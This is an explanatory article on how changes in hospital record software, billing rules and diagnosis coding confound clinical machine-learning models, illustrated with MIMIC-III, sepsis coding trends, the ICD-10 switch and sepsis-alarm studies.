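# Changing institutional practice as a hidden confounder in machine-learning models

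## How a change of practice gets into a model

A machine-learning model is a computer program fitted to past cases with known outcomes. The fitting, called *training*, adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs come close to those outcomes. In medicine, insurance, lending and hiring, the cases come from institutional records. Hospitals and banks keep these records to treat patients, collect payment and satisfy regulators, and their record-keeping changes whenever a payment rule, a machine or a piece of software changes. A model can therefore end up reproducing the effects of a billing rule, a scanner or a lending policy when its builders wanted it to predict illness, a borrower's risk or a worker's ability. Its predictions look good as long as the records are kept in the same way.

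*Institutional practice* means the rules, equipment, software and habits that an organisation uses to measure, record and decide. A *practice regime* is a period or place in which one set of practices is in use, and a change of practice starts a new regime.

### Labels, representations and tests

A model built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, takes a patient's notes and test results as its *input*. The answer it is trained to reproduce is the *label*. Ideally the label would be whether the patient had sepsis, but no hospital has verified this for a million admissions, so builders commonly use the diagnosis code from the bill. That code is a *proxy label*, a recorded outcome that stands in for the *underlying phenomenon*, here the disease. The two can differ widely. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* put sepsis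 at 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019 based on medical records, but at 1.0% based on explicit sepsis codes.

A modern model turns each case into a list of numbers, its *learned representation*, and computes the prediction from that list. Builders train a *foundation model* once on broad data so that others can reuse its representations for many tasks. If a representation retains some trace of the hospital or the year, the model can use it to make predictions, even if no one meant to include it.

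Builders test a model by comparing its predictions with outcomes in cases held back from training. A *random split* draws these cases at random from the same years as the training cases, while a *temporal split* takes them from later years. A common score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about one in five should have the outcome. A model can have a high AUROC and poor calibration. Halving every predicted probability leaves AUROC unchanged, but a model that was well calibrated would then predict only half the observed rates.

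Tests at other institutions are harder to arrange, and for a long time few researchers ran them. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging models. Only 6% of those studies tested models on data from outside the institutions that supplied the training cases.

### The graph and the formula

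Write D for the underlying phenomenon, X for the record that the model reads, Y for the proxy label and R for the practice regime. An arrow means "affects". Builders hope that the data have this structure:

X ← D → Y

The disease leaves signs in the record, and it also leads to the diagnosis code, so signs and code go together. The regime adds another fork:

X ← R → Y

New software changes how the notes look, and a new billing rule changes which patients receive the code. If both changes belong to the same regime, the look of the notes is correlated with the code because the regime affects both, just as the disease does. Training uses only the notes (X) and the code (Y), so nothing in the procedure favours the correlation due to the disease over the one due to the regime.

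R is a *confounder*, a common cause of the inputs and the label that makes them correlate without one explaining the other. The trace R leaves in the record can be a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the underlying phenomenon. Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" for the misleading pattern itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning.

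A rule of probability shows what a model gets out of the regime:

P(Y | X) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(Y | X, r) · P(r | X)

The probability of the label given the record is an average of its probabilities under each regime r, weighted by how probable each regime is given that record. Suppose the same symptoms lead to a code more often under one regime than under another. If the record contains no information about the regime, the weights are roughly the regimes' shares of the training data, and the model has to predict the same averaged probability under every regime. If the record reveals the regime, nearly all the weight falls on that regime, and the model can predict a different probability for each. These separate predictions fit the training labels better, so training moves the model towards them.

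The gain can disappear if the model estimates either factor badly. Its estimate of P(r | X) becomes inaccurate when a trace of the regime appears without the practice that used to accompany it. The training data also provide no basis for estimating P(Y | X, r) for a regime that began after they were collected.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use the same formula with patient groups in place of regimes. In their experiment, they first measured how well a classifier could predict a patient's group from a medical image. The AUROC ranged from 0.64, for sex from photographs of the retina, to 0.99, for sex from chest X-rays. They then corrupted the training labels by marking 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, and tested the resulting disease classifiers on correct labels. Where the group was hard to predict (AUROC below 0.9), they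 found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because what the classifier learned from the correctly labelled group also applied to the mislabelled one. The easier the group was to predict, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. If regimes behave like groups, and the formula gives no reason to think otherwise, uneven labelling does the most damage when the input shows which regime produced the label.

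*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives several reasons why a model would rely on such a trace when the record also holds real signs of disease. Training rewards predictions that match the labels, however the model arrives at them. The shortcut is often easier to learn than the relevant signs, and it may be less noisy. For example, a fixed phrase in a note has almost no noise, unlike the signs of sepsis.

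### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, and 10% of them have sepsis. In the first year, its coders assign a sepsis code to half of the septic patients. Then an insurer starts to pay more for documented sepsis, and the coders assign the code to 80% of them. They never code a patient who does not have sepsis. Coded sepsis rises from 5% of admissions to 8%, although the true rate stays at 10%. In the week of the billing change, the hospital happens to introduce a note template that puts the line "Care plan reviewed" at the top of every note.

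In the pooled data from the two years, the template appears to predict sepsis. Patients with the template have a sepsis code 1.6 times as often as patients without it, and a model that uses only the template reaches an AUROC of about 0.56.

In the next case, the model also reads test results, which we generously assume identify every septic patient. Without the template as an input, its best estimate of a septic patient's chance of getting a code is 65%, the average of 50% and 80%. That is 15 points too high for the first year and 15 too low for the second. With the template, it predicts 50% for the first year and 80% for the second, both correct. The table adds another hospital, which bought the same template but kept the old coding.

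| | First year | Second year | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Septic patients who receive a code | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| All patients who receive a code | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Template in the notes | no | yes | yes |
| Model's prediction for a septic patient | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Model's average prediction | 5% | 8% | 8% |

With a random split, the test cases come from the same two years as the training cases, so the template and the generous coding occur together in both sets, and a model that uses the template outperforms one that ignores it. At the other hospital the two do not go together, and the model predicts codes for 8% of patients, while 5% receive them.

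The failure shows up only in calibration. Every note at the other hospital carries the template, so it cannot change how patients there are ranked, and a tester who looked only at AUROC might miss the failure. If only half the wards had adopted the template, it would have an AUROC of 0.50 there on its own, down from 0.56.

A temporal split helps only if practice changes between the training years and the test years. A model trained on both years will pass a test on a third year if the billing rule and the template both remain in place that year.

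The error matters once someone acts on the score. If the hospital sends an alert at any prediction above 60%, septic patients whose notes carry the template will all trigger it, while equally septic patients on a ward that still uses the old form never will.

Real sepsis codes have drifted in much this way. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) compared billing codes with clinical criteria (a blood culture, several days of antibiotics and signs of organ failure) across 7.8 million admissions from 2009 to 2014. Sepsis was flat by the clinical criteria (+0.6% a year, with a margin of error that included zero) but rose 10.3% a year by explicit codes. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with an explicit code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. That increase is too small to account for the whole rise in codes, and Rhee and colleagues think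 hospitals also came to recognise milder cases.

*Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome* found that coded sepsis at a single hospital rose 9.7% a year while positive blood cultures became rarer. The average number of diagnosis codes per admission, for all conditions, grew 16.6% a year. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* points to greater awareness of sepsis among clinicians and coders, and to financial incentives to code for more severe illness.

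### Inputs, labels and who enters the data

A change in practice can alter the inputs, the label, or which people appear in the data. Jones and Glocker similarly divide disparities between patient groups into those of presentation, annotation and prevalence, and warn that each may need a different remedy.

A new scanner, laboratory method or note template changes a model's inputs, and so does a change in when patients are scanned. In one of Jones and Glocker's examples, clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of the same disease, so the images differ.

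Labels can change when billing rules, diagnostic criteria or coding systems change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, note that hospitals may use different versions of the international classification of diseases, which shifts the labels a model has to match. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of chest X-rays from hospitals with different diagnostic habits. A study's cutoff date can also affect labels. If a study stops counting outcomes on a fixed date, patients scanned shortly before then have had little time for an outcome to appear. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) points out that a model whose inputs reveal the scan date can then infer how much follow-up there was.

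Which patients appear in a dataset depends on admission rules, insurance cover and the choices of whoever assembles it. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) used 4,405 clinical notes from two sources, annotated for mentions of drug abuse. Such mentions appeared in 41.1% of notes on chronic-pain patients at a Seattle hospital and 19.8% of discharge notes from intensive care elsewhere. The researchers attributed the gap mostly to how each set was sampled. A model trained on the mixture can score well by recognising which source a note came from. When the researchers redrew the test set so that more of the positive notes came from intensive care, the model without adjustment for source performed worse.

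Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, repeated the exercise with Llama 2, a large language model. On the clinical notes, its representations were only slightly more robust to provenance-related shifts than a list of the words in each note.

A model can learn a shortcut like the template only if changes in practice affect both its inputs and its labels. If the invented hospital had changed only its coding, with no trace in the notes, the model would have kept its compromise of 65%, and if it had changed only the template, the template would have had no predictive value. But a single change can affect both inputs and labels. Rhee and colleagues left one blood test, lactate, out of their main trend because doctors were ordering it more and more often. With lactate included, sepsis by clinical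 criteria rose 3.5% a year. More frequent testing gives a model more lactate values as inputs and, if the label comes from such criteria, also produces more positive labels.

### Differences between places, changes over time

Two hospitals may code differently for decades, and a model trained on data from both can learn to tell them apart. This shortcut keeps working as long as the model is used only in those two hospitals. A temporal split will not expose it, because both hospitals appear before and after the cut, but testing at a third hospital might.

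A national billing change, by contrast, takes effect at every hospital on the same day, so holding out one hospital does not reveal its effect. The model has to be trained on data from before that date and tested on data from after it. The old billing rules also do not return, so whatever the model learned about them applies to no future patient. Institutions often adopt a change at different times, which creates combinations such as the template with the old coding. An analyst can use those combinations to separate the effects of the two.

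Lasting differences between places are further complicated because the patients differ as well as the practice. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) stress that a hospital's records reflect both the patients it receives and the way its staff test and treat them, and that a learned representation inherits both. They give a stylised example of two hospital systems, where 30% of patients have sepsis in the first and 70% in the second. At both, mortality is 80% with sepsis and 20% without it, and a computed risk flag is wrong 10% of the time. Mortality among flagged patients is nevertheless 67.6% at the first and 77.3% at the second, because a flag is more often correct where sepsis is common. The same figures would arise if the flag were perfect and the two systems gave their patients different care. If the records contain only the site, the flag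 and the outcome, the two explanations cannot be distinguished, however many records there are.

### Shortcut learning, distribution shift and the Lucas critique

Researchers call a model's reliance on such patterns *shortcut learning*, whatever the patterns' origin. The standard example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds by whether there is water in the background. Institutional practice is one of many sources of shortcuts, and an awkward one because the institution can change it overnight.

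*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It can hurt even a model that has learned no shortcut, for instance when a new disease appears. A shortcut can also be harmless until a shift occurs. The most important kind of shift here is what Ding and colleagues call *confounding shift*, in which the rate of positive labels within each source or regime differs between training and use.

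Robert Lucas described a version of this problem in economics in 1976. His paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticised economists for estimating relations from past data and then holding them fixed when simulating new policies. Those relations may change with policy because they come from the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect. In the theory of consumption that Lucas discusses, for example, people spend a steady share of the income they regard as lasting. If past rises in income were mostly temporary, the data will show people spending little of a rise, and that estimate will be too low under a policy that makes rises permanent.

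Lucas argued that good short-term forecasts reveal little about what a new policy would do. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors, which works while the drift is slow. A high score on a random split warrants similar caution.

The parallel is closest where people respond to a rule, as medical coders do to payment rules or loan officers to a change in lending policy. It is weaker when a scanner is replaced, because that breaks a relation in the data without anyone adapting their behavior. Introducing a model can also be the change in policy. Kelly and colleagues note that a predictive algorithm may change clinical practice, and with it the data the algorithm later receives.

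### When institutional information belongs in the model

Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends on the task. An insurer forecasting next month's sepsis claims is predicting the record itself, so the billing rule is part of the subject, and a model that uses the template to forecast 8% is right. Jones and Glocker make the general point that removing information from representations can only worsen performance, unless the information's predictive power is spurious and will disappear where the model is used. The insurer's model still needs new data after the next billing change, because the change will alter the claims it predicts.

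A model can also legitimately use group or site information when it is meant to predict the disease itself. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) acknowledges that models should sometimes use sensitive information about patients, for example when a disease looks different in different groups for biological reasons. Similarly, if two laboratories' machines give different readings for the same blood, a model needs the machine's identity to interpret a reading. Using the machine's identity becomes a problem when it raises or lowers the prediction because of who gets a diagnosis code at that laboratory's hospital.

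## An intensive care unit changes its record system

In 2008 the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced their record software, CareVue, with a product called MetaVision. Staff still measured heart rate, but the database now stored it as item 220045 instead of item 211. Other bedside measurements got new numbers too.

These records make up MIMIC-III, a public database of about 58,900 admissions from 2001 to 2012 that much of the research on clinical prediction relies on. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured how the change of record system affected models of the kind other researchers had been building from these data.

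### Shuffled dates

To protect privacy, the curators of MIMIC-III shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. The intervals within one patient's record remain correct, but nobody can tell which of two patients was admitted first. Researchers therefore could not split the data by time, so they tested their models on random splits.

A random split puts patients from both systems into the training set and the test set. The model can learn one rule for item 211 and another for item 220045, and every test record is in a format that also appears in the training data. In a real hospital in 2008, no model had been trained on the new format. Shuffled dates can even lead researchers to train on newer patients than they test on, as Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018) noted in *Rethinking clinical prediction*, a shorter paper that preceded the main study.

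The item numbers still show which software produced a record, so a researcher could have split the data at the changeover without any dates. But Nestor and colleagues needed the actual year of care to follow performance year by year, and they obtained it under a restricted data agreement.

### Testing by year of care

The researchers used each patient's first stay in intensive care if it lasted at least 36 hours and the patient was over 15, which left 21,877 stays. The models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in the unit (7.4% did) and whether the stay would exceed three days (47.1% did). The inputs were a few demographic facts and hourly values of 181 laboratory results and vital signs. Each hourly value came with the time since staff last took that measurement and a flag for whether they had taken it in that hour.

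The researchers supplied the 181 measurements in four representations:

- Raw items, with a separate input for each item number.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses the inputs into 68 weighted combinations that keep as much of their variation as possible.
- Automatic grouping, in which software reads each item's name and links it to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary.
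- Expert grouping, in which people with clinical knowledge sort the items by hand into 68 concepts, such as heart rate.

They combined these with four types of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest averages many decision trees. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks that process the hourly data in order, and GRU-D has a built-in way of handling missing values. The researchers trained the models under three regimes: once on data from 2001–2002, from scratch each year on the previous year's data alone, or from scratch each year on data from all earlier years. The table gives the results for predicting death under the third, full-history regime. The drop is the largest fall from a model's score in 2003, the first test year.

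| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, expert groups | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw items, performance fell sharply in 2008. Logistic regression seems to have declined less than the random forest, but its average of 0.64 was already poor, so it had less room to fall. For length of stay, the random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with raw items and 0.03 with expert groups. GRU-D deteriorated more slowly for patients with private insurance than for those on Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes.

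The random forest with raw items scored 0.82 on a random split but averaged 0.76 when tested year by year. With expert groups, it scored 0.86 on the random split and averaged 0.85 across the years. A builder who looked only at the random split would have concluded that grouping raised the score by 0.04, when it raised the yearly average by 0.09.

### Why more history and compression failed

Under the full-history regime, a model tested on 2008 patients had trained on data from 2001 to 2007. Its rule for heart rate used item 211, which was now empty. Heart rates were now in item 220045, which had been empty for every training patient, so the model had no basis for using it. More years of CareVue data would only have refined the rule for item 211.

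Old data can also slow the recovery. A year after the changeover, MetaVision patients were still a small minority of the training set. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Training on the previous year alone did not prevent the drop in performance either, because for 2008 that meant training on CareVue data from 2007. In the 2018 paper, which used random forests, only expert groups combined with all earlier data kept performance at the expected level throughout.

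PCA did worse than raw items when Nestor and colleagues tested it over time. It builds its combinations from variation in the training data, and the MetaVision items did not vary before 2008. It also could not link items 211 and 220045, which measure the same thing, because almost no patient had both. On a random split, PCA had appeared to improve two of the three models they tried, raising logistic regression from 0.71 to 0.79 and LSTM from 0.70 to 0.75. A nonlinear compression method did no better over time.

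Expert grouping worked because it added a fact that the training data lacked, that the two item numbers both mean heart rate. The researchers converted the items in each group to common units and averaged them, so the heart-rate input continued across the changeover. They also merged different measurements of the same quantity, such as glucose from a finger prick and from a blood sample. Grouping reduced the share of missing hourly values from over 90% to 78%.

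The relationships between clinical measurements and patient outcomes had mostly stayed the same. In the 2018 paper, a random forest trained on 2001–2002 data used only the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside score of consciousness. Its AUROC for predicting death stayed above 0.77 for as long as the hospital recorded the score.

Someone has to draw up the groups by hand, and the list for this database does not fit another hospital's. Grouping also only partly fixed the problem, leaving the LSTM with a drop of 0.13.

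### Matching items by name

Jen Gong, Tristan Naumann and colleagues had tried to automate the matching in 2017, using the same changeover. *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks* (Naumann, 2018) describes the work in full. The team split MIMIC-III patients by record system, with 18,244 in CareVue and 12,701 in MetaVision, and excluded 120 whose stays spanned both. They gave a logistic regression a standard severity score and the number of times each item was recorded in the first 24 hours, but not the measured values. They trained it on data from one system and tested it on data from the other.

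Software matched the items by searching their names for concepts in the Unified Medical Language System. The model then counted these concepts instead of the items. For example, the preferred setting kept two concepts from the name "ankle brachial index left": "ankle brachial index" and "left".

Using concepts helped most in predicting stays longer than 11.3 days, with training on CareVue and testing on MetaVision. With a gap of 24 hours between the last input and the first outcome counted, AUROC was 0.70 for a model trained on all CareVue items and 0.77 for one trained on concepts. A third model, trained only on items that exist in both systems, reached 0.74. It did better than the first model despite having less information, presumably because it did not depend on items missing from MetaVision. For predicting death, the gains from concepts were smaller, though always at least 0.01. Within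 a single system, switching to concepts lowered AUROC by at most 0.008.

Even with all CareVue items, the model's performance did not collapse as the random forest's did in the later study. I would not read much into the difference, because the experiments differed in several ways. Gong's team kept laboratory tests and prescriptions, many of which had the same codes in both systems, and the severity score also carried over.

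Automatic matching has trouble with CareVue's item descriptions because staff could type them freely, which led to misspellings and inconsistent abbreviations, and because short names give little context for choosing among meanings. When Nestor and colleagues tested this kind of grouping, it helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but did not help the random forest or LSTM recover.

### A crude break

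The new software changed the models' inputs but had little to do with the label, since a death in intensive care does not depend on an item number. The case therefore shows that a model can depend on a record system, but not that a model used the system as a clue to the outcome, as the invented hospital's model used the template.

The pooled data did contain such a clue, but it was weak. In Naumann's figures, 10.7% of CareVue patients died in hospital, compared with 8.9% of MetaVision patients, so a model trained on both could predict a lower risk of death when a record contained a MetaVision item. By those counts, a prediction based on the software alone would have an AUROC of about 0.525. The models that failed in 2008 had been trained only on CareVue records, so they could not have learned this clue.

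Vanishing items are also easy to notice, because an input suddenly becomes empty. Other changes leave the item number in place. In 2004, for instance, the hospital abruptly began recording one blood-pressure item, number 6702, much more often. With expert groups, performance stayed fairly steady through such changes, which suggests that ordinary drift did little harm to how the models ranked patients.

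It may still have harmed calibration, which Nestor and colleagues did not report. They cite Davis and colleagues (2017), who found that models predicting kidney injury in hospital largely kept their performance over nine years, but their calibration deteriorated.

Death in intensive care may also be too easy to predict for gradual change to show. In the 2018 paper, a random forest trained with expert groups on only 220 patients from 2001–2002 reached 0.69 on patients from 2012. Training on nine times as many patients raised that only to 0.74.

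### Foundation models that read names

Most foundation models for health records have a fixed vocabulary. They learn a list of numbers for each code in the training data and have none for a code that appears later, so renumbering can reduce their accuracy much as it reduced the random forest's. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) found that classifiers built on the representations these models learn can perform much worse on a new dataset, and that training the underlying model further helps.

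An alternative is to give the model each item's name and use a language model to represent its meaning. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) describes two earlier systems that did this. DescEmb encodes the descriptions of codes, and GenHPF turns whole database tables into text.

Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) describe the closest recent counterpart to the 2008 changeover in *PORTER*. Their model uses a language model with fixed weights to turn each event's name into numbers. A separate component adds the measured value, and a third network learns how events follow one another. They trained the model on records from a children's hospital in Toronto, with event names from a standard medical vocabulary, then replaced those names with the hospital's own. The patients, events and outcomes stayed the same, but only two of the 19,686 event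 descriptions in the standard vocabulary also appeared among the hospital's 523,724.

Over 74 prediction tasks, average AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.848. A fixed-vocabulary model trained from scratch on the new names, which served as the reference, reached 0.873. Guo and colleagues describe the 0.848 as recovering 97.1% of the reference model's AUROC, but this overstates the recovery because guessing scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the share is about 93%.

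To test how much the meaning of the names helped, they also trained a version that gave each name a random list of numbers. It scored 0.879 with the original names, almost as well as the full model, but only 0.780 with the new ones. Knowing what the names meant therefore helped very little until the names changed. Using a larger language model did not improve the result. One with 8 billion parameters scored 0.840 on the new names, slightly below the 0.848 of a biomedical model with 0.1 billion.

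This test was easier than the one the Boston models faced in 2008. Guo and colleagues kept the main model fixed but used known outcomes to refit the final classifier for each task on records with the new names. A hospital has no such outcomes on its first day with new software. Refitting probably also explains why the random version still reached 0.780.

They refitted the classifiers again when they moved the model to MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. A fixed-vocabulary model discarded the 69% of events that it had no entry for, yet it scored 0.810, compared with 0.823 for the model that read names. The remaining events evidently held much of the same information. MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, so it offers little chance to repeat the CareVue experiment. But its curators now release each patient's approximate period of care, which Guo and colleagues used to test on later patients.

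Other results on language models are mixed. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026) compared general language models with CLMBR-T-Base, a foundation model trained on health-record codes. According to the paper's *Author Correction* (2026), the language-model approach did better on four tasks of an American benchmark and worse on one when there were very few training examples per task (the 8-shot setting). On most tasks, the researchers could not tell which was better.

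*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) found that training on the names of codes instead of the codes themselves made its model worse. The model transferred well between health systems when their codes were aligned first, which is closer to what the experts did by hand for MIMIC-III. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) found that a language model that read records as text had the best AUROC on four MIMIC-IV tasks, but only after further training on health records. Language models without such training scored between 0.528 and 0.627, so general knowledge of medical words helped them little.

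*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines models from past periods with a little current data, without relying on names, to build a set of plausible future models. It then chooses the predictor with the best worst-case performance across that set. In suicide-risk records from 2005 to 2021, a period that includes the US switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes, its performance was more stable than that of the comparison methods.

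Even if every item name were translated correctly, hospitals would still differ in how they treat patients. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) trained models on Taiwanese insurance records and transferred them to American data. Predictions of diseases such as heart attack and pancreatic cancer transferred well from few examples, while predictions of intensive-care admission and readmission appeared more sensitive to local care. The paper suggests that disease risk depends more on biology that the two populations share, while admissions depend more on local rules and available beds. Its experiments did not isolate the cause.

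## Billing rules and diagnosis codes change

The Boston hospital's new software in 2008 renumbered the models' inputs but didn't change the outcomes. A change in billing can alter both, because many models use diagnosis codes as inputs and many are trained to predict them.

### From a diagnosis to a payment

A doctor in an American hospital writes a diagnosis in the notes. After the patient leaves, a coder translates it into a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The hospital puts the codes on a claim, and the insurer uses them to sort the stay into a payment category. The category depends mostly on the main reason for the stay, but secondary diagnoses can move the stay into a category that pays more.

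Suppose a patient's blood count falls after bowel surgery. Coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis from a laboratory value alone, so the claim will include anaemia if the surgeon writes "anaemia", but not if the surgeon notes only the number. The hospital may earn more for the same operation when the diagnosis is included.

In 2007 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, tied its payment categories explicitly to severity of illness, and hospitals worked hard to improve their documentation. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* tracked the codes for organ failure against fixed clinical criteria in 191,695 admissions with a suspected infection at two Boston hospitals from 2005 to 2013. For kidney failure, the criterion was a large rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys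 fail.

Among patients who met that criterion, the share with a kidney-failure code rose from 59.3% to 87.5%. Coders also began to use the code for milder cases, and the average creatinine rise among patients given the code fell from 1.99 to 1.49 milligrams per decilitre. Kidney-failure codes rose from 322 to 547 per 10,000 admissions, while the number of patients who met the fixed criterion fell from 354 to 260 per 10,000, although that decline was not statistically significant. A model trained to predict the code in 2005 would have learned a stricter definition of kidney failure than coders were using in 2013.

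Payment may not be the whole explanation. Also in 2007, a group of specialists published a definition of acute kidney injury that counted a creatinine rise of only 0.3 milligrams per decilitre, where the earlier standard required a 1.5-fold increase. The timing therefore cannot separate the two causes. Thrombocytopenia, a low platelet count, offers better evidence because it was not on Medicare's list of major complications. Of the seven kinds of organ failure in the study, it was the only one that coders did not become more likely to record when it was present. Its codes rose by 51%, about as much as its clinical markers, which rose by 50%. This is only one exception, but it is consistent with payment having driven much of the increase in coding for the other conditions.

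### Sepsis in claims and in charts

In the national comparison by Rhee and colleagues, sepsis codes became much more common while the rate of sepsis by clinical criteria stayed flat. As coders included milder cases, the coded patients became less likely to die. Hospital mortality fell 7.0% a year among patients with sepsis codes and 3.3% a year among those who met the clinical criteria. Over five years, a 7% annual decline compounds to about 30%, so a model calibrated on coded patients in 2009 would have predicted far too many deaths by 2014.

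Even the smaller decline came partly from a change in practice. Hospitals were sending more of these patients to hospices, where deaths don't count as hospital deaths. When Rhee and colleagues combined death and discharge to a hospice into one outcome, the decline was 1.3% a year and no longer statistically significant.

The clinical criteria are also an imperfect measure of sepsis. When doctors reviewed 510 charts, the criteria had caught 69.7% of sepsis cases and the explicit codes 32.3%. About seven in ten patients flagged by the criteria had sepsis, as did three in four of those with an explicit code. The criteria have the advantage of staying the same from year to year, as long as doctors keep ordering the same tests.

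Diagnosis codes can become less common while the disease becomes more common. In *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, sepsis by clinical criteria rose 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018, while sepsis by explicit codes fell 4.0% a year. A correction based on the American trend, in which codes rose faster than the disease, would have made the Hong Kong figures less accurate. In England, *Sepsis recording in primary care electronic health records* found that first sepsis episodes became more common in the records of family doctors and hospitals between 2002 and 2017, while deaths from sepsis peaked in 2007–2011. Better treatment and readier use of the diagnosis could each account for some of that difference.

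### The switch to ICD-10

Sepsis coding changed gradually over years, but the United States switched to a new set of diagnosis codes on 1 October 2015. It moved from the ninth revision of the ICD, which had about 14,000 codes, to the tenth, which has about 68,000.

Heslin, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *Trends in Opioid-related Inpatient Stays*, counted hospital stays with an opioid diagnosis in 14 states, which together had about 26% of the country's acute hospital discharges. The count rose 14.1%, from 53,422 in the last quarter before the switch to ICD-10 codes to 60,936 in the first quarter after it. It grew by 5.0% a quarter before the switch and 3.5% a quarter afterwards. If the earlier growth had continued, the first ICD-10 quarter would have had about 4,800 fewer stays.

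The new system included 14 codes for "unspecified" opioid use, which had no equivalent in ICD-9. They appeared in 4,041 stays, equal to 53.8% of the increase. Heslin and colleagues suggest that coders found these codes convenient when the notes mentioned opioids without much detail.

Individual categories of code changed more than the total did, some rising and others falling. Stays with a code for adverse effects of prescribed opioids rose 63.2% in that quarter, while stays coded as opioid abuse fell 21.1% and poisonings fell 12.4%. Among patients aged 65 and over, stays with any opioid code rose by about half. Nothing that happened to patients that autumn would explain such large changes. A model that predicted the right number of abuse codes in the summer would have predicted about 27% too many in the autumn with the same patients. A similar model for adverse effects would have predicted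 only about 61% of the codes that appeared.

The same problem affects policy evaluation. Forty states had laws protecting people who called for help during an overdose, and Heslin and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the effect of the coding change for an effect of those laws. Chen and colleagues treat the opioid spike as a standard example of a shift in labels. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* found that recorded rates of brain injury and firearm injury among young adults also rose at the switch, while rates for some other kinds of injury fell.

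### Sepsis models across the switch

Heslin and colleagues counted codes but did not test any models. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), a project with the news site STAT, tested models to find out how the performance of two commercial sepsis alarms would change over time. The companies that made the alarms, Epic and Dascena, had not released their models, so the researchers built their own from the inputs each company was known to use. Dascena's inputs were age and six vital signs. Epic's had more than 40, including laboratory results, medication orders and chronic illnesses, and the researchers identified nine of those illnesses by their ICD codes.

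The data came from about 50,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2019. Yang and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in order, to predict from 24 hours of records whether sepsis would begin six hours later. They trained the models on data from 2008–2010 and tested them on other patients from those years and on patients from three later periods. Then they retrained the Epic-style models without the ICD codes. The table gives average AUROC over three runs, with results from a random split of all the years for comparison.

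| Model and inputs | Random split | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, Epic without codes | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, Epic without codes | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
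| Neural network, Dascena | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Logistic regression, Dascena | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs ended up performing close to chance. Its score fell by 0.204 with the codes but only 0.045 without them, so the codes account for roughly 78% of its decay. The timing also fits, since the two versions scored nearly the same in 2011–2013 and separated in the block that contains October 2015. On the random split, the codes had improved the network's score by only 0.004, so a builder who kept them gained almost nothing and took on most of the later loss.

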